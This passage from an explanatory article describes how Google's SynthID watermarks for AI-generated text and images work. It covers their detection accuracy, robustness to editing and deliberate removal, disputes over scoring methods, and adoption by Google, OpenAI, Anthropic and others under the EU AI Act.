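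Even with a detection rate of 85% at a 1% FPR, the results need careful interpretation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Axios (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*) that teachers would have to think about the probabilities in a sophisticated way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 essays come from the marked model. The detector would flag about 43 of them, along with about 10 of the other 950, so nearly one in five flagged essays would be flagged wrongly. Dathathri and colleagues partly address this by letting the detector give no verdict when the result is uncertain. It can then reach a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 1% on the texts it does classify.

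### Speed

A watermark for a public chatbot also has to be fast. Gemma 7B-IT took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with it, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and Soft Red List 0.28%. The time the watermark adds stays the same as models grow, so it becomes a smaller share of the total time per token.

Large services often use speculative sampling, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the system down, while the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. They tested the fast version with Gemma 2B-IT proposing three tokens at a time to Gemma 7B-IT, which accepted about as many as it did without a watermark.

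### Editing, unmarked models and forgery

Google DeepMind reports that the watermark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that a thorough rewrite or a translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. This is partly because the seed generator makes each token's g-values depend on the four tokens before it, so one changed word can spoil the evidence at five positions. If an editor replaced a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) would still have their original token and context. The detector finds the pattern again as soon as it reaches five original tokens in a row. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) states that a longer context makes the watermark easier to detect but more fragile.

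Ordinary editing can make a text watermark much harder to detect. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector for OpenAI's watermark caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. These figures do not carry over directly to SynthID-Text.

Like any watermark, SynthID-Text depends on the producer's cooperation. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this cooperation is hard to enforce with open models, which people run on their own machines.

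Forgery is another weakness that researchers are still studying. Hugging Face advises developers to keep their watermark settings private because others might otherwise copy the mark. Outsiders can tell that a model uses the scheme even without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a statistical test that recognised SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B from the model's answers alone. The result means the pattern is hidden only from ordinary readers, although recognising a watermark is much easier than forging one.

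### Disagreements about the score

Later critics have focused on how the detector adds up the evidence. The mean score gives every layer equal weight, although the later layers carry less of the signal. Omidi and colleagues proved that as the number of layers grows, the true positive rate under the mean score rises to a peak and then falls until it equals the false positive rate, at which point the detector does no better than chance. They also designed an attack that exploits this. Omidi, Dong and Wang say in the abstract of a shorter paper, *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, that the attack completely breaks SynthID-Text.

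That claim is too broad, because the proof applies only to the mean score. Most experiments in the original paper use a Bayesian score, which is trained on marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a text carries the watermark. Omidi and colleagues also proved that extra layers never reduce detection under the Bayesian score, though this score takes more computation.

The Bayesian score has a different problem. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, argues that there is no principled way to set the score's threshold to guarantee, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. Dathathri and colleagues set theirs by experiment, using human answers to 10,000 questions. The 100 highest-scoring answers are enough to estimate a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but a threshold for one in 10,000 would depend on a single answer.

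Dathathri and colleagues also describe versions of the mean score whose false positive rate can be calculated by treating the g-values of unmarked text as independent coin tosses. Blopig's article warns that tables, citation lists and other repetitive writing produce the same seeds repeatedly, which breaks the assumption of independence unless the detector ignores the repeats.

A weighted mean that counts early layers more heavily is a compromise, and *TextSeal* uses one to test SynthID-Text. Independent researchers disagree about how much it helps. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) says that a plain average dilutes the strong signal from the early layers. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) omits the weighted version because it performs much like the plain one, especially at high temperatures. The two views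 are compatible if high temperatures leave more entropy for the later layers.

Outsiders have had to test the open-source version of SynthID-Text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested the scheme on Gemma-2-9b-it because Google's service reported only a yes-or-no result, with no score to analyse. Such studies can test the algorithm but cannot measure the error rates of the detector Google runs for Gemini.

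### Where SynthID-Text is in use

Google introduced the watermark in the Gemini app and website in May 2024 and released the code that October through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers choose their own secret keys and train a detector for each configuration. Hugging Face recommends using at least 10,000 examples to train each detector.

At first, text that other companies' software requested through Gemini's API carried no watermark. The 2024 black-box test found no sign of SynthID-Text in the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which matched what Google had said. API text now apparently does carry the watermark, according to a reply that corrects an earlier answer in the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*

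The European Union's AI Act has since brought text watermarks into much wider use. Since 2 August 2026, it has required AI providers to mark generated content in machine-readable form, with a transition period for older systems. In July, Google announced that it was signing the accompanying code of practice (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Anthropic signed the same month and applies a version of SynthID-Text to its Claude models worldwide. OpenAI introduced its own watermark in October but warned in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that the technology is at an early stage and has significant limitations.

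According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers the company's current models and several older ones, though it may be unreliable on six of the older ones when developers change the sampling settings. A positive result means that Claude probably processed the text at some point, not necessarily that Claude wrote it. For example, if someone writes an essay and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. Only selected organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, can currently use the detector.

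## How does SynthID-Image work across Google's products, and how far can it be relied on?

Unlike SynthID-Text, SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark, added after the image is generated. Sven Gowal led the work, and Hayes was one of the nine core contributors. Their paper cites Hayes and Danezis's 2017 paper and ReSWAT among the earlier post-hoc methods they followed. By October 2025, when the SynthID-Image paper came out, Google was using the system on all its AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

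### A trained encoder

SynthID-Image has two neural networks. The encoder *f* takes a finished image *x* and returns a marked copy, *f*(*x*). The detector *g* decides whether an image carries the mark. Training adjusts both networks to solve one problem:

minimise over *f* and *g*: E [ ℓ(*g*(*T*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + ℓ(*g*(*T*(*x*)), unmarked) ], with *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

As in ReSWAT, ℓ penalises wrong answers and E is an average. Here the average is over images and randomly chosen transformations *T*. The function *d* measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

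SynthID-Image does the heavy computation once, in training, whereas ReSWAT optimises every image separately. Speed matters because users are waiting for their pictures, and Gowal and colleagues aim for watermarking to add less than 10% to image generation time.

The two methods also train for robustness differently. ReSWAT trains on the worst of a few random edits, while SynthID-Image trains for good average performance across edits. A good average can hide complete failure on one type of edit. A detector that missed every image altered by one of 30 equally common edits, but caught all the others, would still recognise 96.7% of marked images.

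The encoder can also write a payload, which the detector has to recover bit by bit. Gowal and colleagues train detection and payload recovery as separate problems. Many other methods have no separate detection score. They count how many recovered bits match an expected message, which works only if the detector knows that message. SynthID-Image can report a watermark without reading the payload, and Google can decide later what the bits should mean.

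### Why the watermark does not depend on the image generator

Google has many image models and keeps replacing them. A generative watermark depends on a particular model's design, so Google would need a separate detector for each model, or a single detector trained to recognise all their marks. With a post-hoc watermark, one detector can cover every model, and the payload can record which model made the image. Engineers can also repair the watermark or switch it off without changing the generator.

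A post-hoc watermark always alters the image, while some generative watermarks provably cause no loss of quality. However, generative watermarks can make a model's output less varied, which Gowal and colleagues consider very hard to test for. The effect of a post-hoc watermark is easier to check because the watermarked image can be compared with the original.

During development, team members looked at original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The test images included many that are hard to mark invisibly and rare in standard photograph collections, such as black-and-white pictures, logos with a few flat colours, and slow gradients.

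### Tests of SynthID-O

The paper reports tests of SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, but gives no detection rates for the version Google uses on its own images. SynthID-O stores a 136-bit payload in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

Gowal and colleagues tested robustness on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using 30 common transformations, each at a random strength and again at its harshest setting. They set each method's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the harshest settings. The table shows the resulting true positive rates for SynthID-O, Meta's WAM (Watermark Anything) and an older method called StegaStamp. WAM had the next best overall results after SynthID-O. StegaStamp's figures are approximate because of tied scores.

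| Transformations | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 72.5% |
| All, harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% | 66.7% |
| Colour, harshest | 100.00% | 84.00% | 99.8% |
| Noise, harshest | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.0% |
| Spatial, harshest | 99.97% | 76.04% | 15.6% |
| Combinations, harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27.5% |

SynthID-O's advantage comes mostly from its performance on spatial changes and combinations of edits. Its separate detection score helps with the combinations. When Gowal and colleagues instead detected the watermark by matching payload bits, the true positive rate on the harshest combinations fell from 98.06% to about 92%.

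The payload is more fragile than the watermark. At the harshest settings, SynthID-O recovered 98.07% of the bits on average, which leaves two or three of the 136 wrong. On the harshest combinations it recovered 89.46%, leaving about 14 wrong. These tests used no error correction, so a company that needs to read the whole message after heavy editing would have to use some of the bits for redundancy.

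To test quality, the team collected 10,000 human ratings for each method, half on marked images and half on unmarked ones. Raters saw one image at a time and looked for visible flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest, and StegaStamp the most. VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q scored poorly with the raters, though both did well on automated quality measures.

These are strong results, but the developers chose the 30 transformations and tuned their strengths, keeping edits that left the picture usable. None of the transformations represents an attacker trying to defeat the detector. Raters judged the quality of generated pictures at 1536 by 1536 pixels, while the main robustness tests used photographs resized to 512 by 512. Higher resolution makes it easier to hide a watermark of the same robustness, so a small image may not have both the quality and the robustness reported.

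### From a score to a verdict

Many earlier methods set the detection threshold by treating each payload bit of an unmarked image as a fair coin toss, but real bits usually do not behave that way. Gowal and colleagues instead compare the image with *n* calibration examples, which are unmarked images kept out of training:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high as the image) / (*n* + 1)

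A small *p*-value means that an unmarked image would rarely score so high. If the new image outscores all of 999 examples, *p* is 1/1000, or 0.001. If two of them score at least as high, *p* is 0.003. No image can get a value below 0.001, so 999 examples are just enough for an FPR of 0.1%. An FPR of one in a million would need at least 999,999 examples.

The method guarantees an FPR no higher than the chosen cut-off if the images people check resemble the calibration examples. If people start uploading a different kind of image, the operator can replace the examples without retraining the detector. The examples can also include edited copies of the same image. Including them doubles the guaranteed upper limit on the FPR, although Gowal and colleagues never saw the actual rate rise.

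A second *p*-value, calculated from marked examples, shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked image. The operator can use the two *p*-values to limit both false alarms and missed watermarks if the detector can abstain on unclear cases, as SynthID-Text's detector can.

Even a low FPR produces many false alarms at the scale Gowal and colleagues expect, with detectors checking most of the content that people share on the web. At an FPR of 0.1%, a million unmarked images would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the batch also contained 10,000 marked images, a detector with a TPR of 99.72% would find 9,972 of them, and about 9% of its positive results would be wrong. With only 1,000 marked images, about half of its positive results would be wrong.

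Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. That may be reasonable for a single picture that already looks suspicious, but not for every positive result in a large scan. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the FAQ for Google's public detector acknowledges false alarms in very rare cases, and found no published accuracy rates for the detector. A correct positive result can also mislead, because Google's tools mark images that they edit as well as images that they generate, so the original may have been a real photograph.

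### Deliberate attacks

Gowal and colleagues set out a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Some attackers want to remove a watermark, forge one or change its payload. Others try to steal the networks or their secret keys as a first step. Attackers may have only black-box access, the full model, or something in between.

An attacker who has the same image with and without the watermark has a large advantage. Google can keep the unmarked originals of its own images private, but a company that buys watermarking as a service sees both versions. If Google released the encoder publicly, anyone could produce such pairs.

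The team trained the networks to resist some attacks and made the watermark depend on the image, so a pattern copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. Flaws in the encoder are the hardest to fix because images already in circulation keep the old watermark, which Google must still be able to recognise. Google can update the detector at any time.

Gowal and colleagues write that training against a worst-case attacker "remains largely unsolved" and that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make black-box attacks too expensive on a large scale, and they enforce robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power. The paper includes a table of results for ordinary edits but not one for attacks.

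In an outside test, *MarkNull* (2026) tried several removal methods on 20 watermarked images from Google's Imagen 3 and used Gemini to check for the watermark. The watermark survived one method but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few for a precise failure rate, but the result suggests that the watermark is much less reliable against deliberate removal than after ordinary editing, where its TPR is above 99%.

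Public access to a detector also helps attackers, who can use it to check whether an attempt has worked. In the ReSWAT tests, extra queries made forgery easier. Google sets daily limits on its public detector and bans automated bulk checking. For images, the detector reports only whether a watermark is present.

### When the detector finds nothing

A missing watermark may only mean that the generator did not use SynthID when it made the image. Gowal and colleagues also note that a company can choose not to mark some difficult content, such as nearly uniform images. Editing may also have damaged the watermark, even if the changes were not extreme. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image after someone had photographed it on a screen.

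Gowal and colleagues therefore expect companies to combine watermarks with other evidence. The main alternative is a metadata standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its Content Credentials are attached to a file and record where the content came from and how it has changed. They can describe an ordinary photograph as well as an AI image, so they can support a claim that a picture is authentic, which a missing watermark cannot do. But software often strips metadata by accident, and taking a screenshot loses it, while a watermark in the pixels can survive.

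A company can also keep a record of what its models produce. In similarity search, a neural network reduces each generated image to a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which the company stores in a database. To check a picture later, the company computes its embedding and looks for a close match. This can identify an image that has lost its watermark, but unrelated images sometimes match, more often as the database grows. Storage also costs money, so the company may have to delete older entries.

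Because the two methods fail in different ways, Gowal and colleagues suggest using them together against forgery. An image would count as genuine output only if it had the right payload and matched a stored embedding. A forger who copied the watermark onto an unrelated photograph would fail the embedding check. But this rule would reject real output whose embedding the company had deleted, so it suits accusations better than routine labelling.

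### SynthID in late 2026

Google has greatly expanded its use of SynthID since the paper appeared. By May 2026 it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). By October the number of images and videos was over 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The growth since 2025 is hard to measure exactly because the paper counted individual video frames, and a short clip contains hundreds.

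Google widened public access in stages. It opened a detector website to early testers in May 2025 (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*) and later added image and video checks to the Gemini app. For video, Google explains that Gemini can report the watermark separately for sound and picture, for example in ten seconds of the audio but nowhere in the visuals. The checks reached Search and Chrome in May 2026. On 7 October, Google announced a standalone platform for the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Simons reports that anyone can now use the detector website, synthid.com, if they sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. According to Rijo, Google says it handles a million checks a day.

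Other companies have adopted the watermark. OpenAI added it to its image tools in May 2026 and launched its own checking page, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The public website recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, while Gemini recognises only Google's. Massin also lists the audio company ElevenLabs as a partner.

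Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, which needs its own detector, so someone tracing an unfamiliar picture may have to try several websites. EBU Spotlight cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped.

In the United States, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, including one to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and images. Google launched SynthID five weeks later, according to PPC Land. Indicator now describes the commitments as defunct. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act now legally requires marking, and Massin presents SynthID and C2PA metadata as part of Google's work on transparency.
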